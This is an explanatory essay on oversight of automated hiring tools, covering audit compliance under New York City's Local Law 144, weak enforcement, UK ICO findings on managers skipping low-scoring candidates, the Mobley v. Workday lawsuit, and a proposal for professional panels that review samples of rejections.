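*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of compliance, found very few audits. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After later checks and replies from employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

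The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to only 20 of the 391 employers, and 9% if it applied to 200. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools count. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

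An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it chose not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs but used them elsewhere.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that hired Cornell University graduates or offered popular internships, so compliance may differ among other employers, such as those of warehouse workers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

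The published audits may be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were below 0.8, although auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market scored below that. Several auditors also said clients had paid for audits and then not published them. An employer can sensibly keep a bad audit private, because the fine for not publishing may cost less than a discrimination lawsuit.

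This incentive may have become stronger in New York. In December 2025 the state wrote into its human rights law that a hiring practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and that no alternative that discriminates less would work. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant start a case, so employers have another reason to fix their tools or to avoid publishing.

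### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants often don't know that software rejected them. The department received only two complaints during the period covered by the state comptroller's December 2025 audit report. That period ran from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

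RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The staff also tested the complaint line, which misrouted 75% of their calls. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The comparison suggests that the department missed warning signs, although the 17 instances are only potential breaches.

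Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more money and more technical staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. However, no fines under Local Law 144 appear to have been published so far.

### Managers who skip the low scores

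British employers have also argued that their managers make the decisions. In 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose who advanced. But *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

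The ICO describes a manager who sees candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications, perhaps some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them. A rejected candidate can therefore miss out on the proper human attention that the successful candidate for the same job received.

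These findings don't show how many British employers work this way. The ICO also cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 human resources and recruitment staff said they automated rejections entirely, but a company that sells background checks ran the survey. Even so, the findings are a good reason to doubt an employer's claim that a human reviews every application.

The ICO expects employers to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about a candidate or give candidates the legal safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to challenge the result. It could check whether people are meaningfully involved by asking how often managers open low-scoring applications and how often they advance one. Similar figures would help New York City test an employer's claim that its software doesn't play the main role in hiring decisions.

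### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, applicants could hold a vendor responsible for a tool that many employers use. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide age discrimination case (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). The certification allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join, but the court did not find that the software discriminated.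 Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

The case could produce evidence about age that Local Law 144's audits don't require. It also shows why outside reviewers couldn't examine every rejection. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. If applicants appealed one rejection in 1,000, reviewers would have 1.1 million appeals to examine.

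### Psychologists, works councils and human review

Several arrangements resemble parts of a professional review body, but none lets a rejected applicant take a case to an outside professional.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation by psychologists | A whole test or tool | A psychologist, usually hired by the employer or vendor |
| German works councils' experts | AI used in a workplace | An expert whom the council and employer agree on |
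| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through platforms | The platform's staff |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | A person involved in the employer's decision |

Occupational psychologists can assess whether a hiring test is valid, which the impact ratio does not measure. They compare people's scores with their later job performance, or check that the test measures skills the job needs. Federal guidelines from 1978 expect US employers to have evidence of validity if a test disadvantages a protected group.

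Employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, just as banks never learn whether refused borrowers would have repaid. A validated tool can also make many mistakes. If it correctly identifies 70% of capable applicants and 500 capable people apply, it will reject 150 of them even when it works as expected.

In Germany, elected works councils represent employees. Since 2021, a council that must assess an employer's use of AI has not had to prove that it needs an expert. The employer pays, but the two sides must agree on the expert and the cost or go to a labour court. This gives workers technical advice they might not otherwise be able to afford, although an employer could delay it by disputing the fee.

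Works councils also have some power over individual hires. In companies with more than 20 eligible employees, the employer generally needs the council's consent to hire someone and must show the council all applications, including rejected ones. A council could then notice that software had screened out well-qualified people. However, it can refuse consent only on certain grounds, such as a breach of law or of agreed selection guidelines. It can't object just because it prefers another candidate, and its main duty is to existing employees.

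The EU's Platform Work Directive gives couriers, drivers and others who work through platforms a stronger right to have automated decisions reviewed. EU countries have until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must explain significant automated decisions and reply to a request for review within two weeks. Only a human can decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If a decision violates the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

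The directive also protects the staff who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding them. That protection would have helped naviHealth's employees, who reportedly risked discipline for missing the software's targets. Workers' representatives can use an expert of their choice, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. But the platform's own staff still review individual decisions, and only people already working through the platform have the right to a review.

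California's SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, requires human involvement in decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. An employer that relied mainly on software must notify the employee, provide a human contact and explain how to request access to information, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. These rules could help dismissed employees but don't help job applicants.

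### How a professional panel could work

A professional panel could examine a sample of rejections without deciding who gets the job. If software rejected 19,000 of 20,000 applicants, the panel could take 400 of the rejected applications at random and mix in 100 that the software accepted. Two reviewers, an occupational psychologist and someone with experience of the job, would judge each application against the employer's stated criteria. The reviewers shouldn't know what the software recommended, since people in the Washington experiment readily followed biased advice.

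If the panel found that 20 of the 400 rejected applicants should have advanced, the software probably rejected between 600 and 1,450 such applicants overall. If the reviewers rated the accepted and rejected applications about equally, the employer would have good reason to doubt that the software was measuring its criteria at all.

At ten minutes per reviewer for each file, this would take about 167 hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost $16,700, or 84 cents per applicant. A large employer could afford that, but a shop hiring one assistant could not reasonably pay for a panel. Small employers that use the same vendor could share a panel, provided it reported any employer whose results were unusually bad.

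A random sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If the software wrongly rejected only 20 of the 19,000, as in the ICO's example, a sample of 400 would have about a two in three chance of missing all of them. Applicants who can show that they meet the minimum criteria should therefore also have a right to appeal. The employer could correct obvious mistakes first and send only the remaining disputes to an outside reviewer.

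The panel could also choose which rejections to examine. Barach tested a method that changes the details in an application that reveal or suggest the applicant's sex, race or age, and checks whether the software's decision changes. Reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

That result is promising but probably overstates how well the method works. Barach, an independent researcher, used public census data on income, not hiring records. He also counted people as harmed if changing those details would have reversed their rejection, which is close to what the method measures. The method can miss discrimination through details that nobody thought to change, so a panel should use it alongside a random sample.

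Employers could reasonably object that review would delay hiring. The panel could work during the application period and finish before interviews begin, so the employer could add wrongly rejected applicants to the next round. If the job had already been filled, the employer could offer those applicants an interview for the next similar vacancy. Neither remedy would require the employer to hire anyone.

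Lawsuits may worry employers more than the cost. A report that software had wrongly rejected 950 people would be useful evidence against the employer, and New York's experience suggests that some companies would rather not publish such findings. A state could bar applicants from using the report in court if the employer fixed the fault and reconsidered the people affected. Some applicants would lose a chance at compensation, but without that protection many employers would probably resist having a panel.
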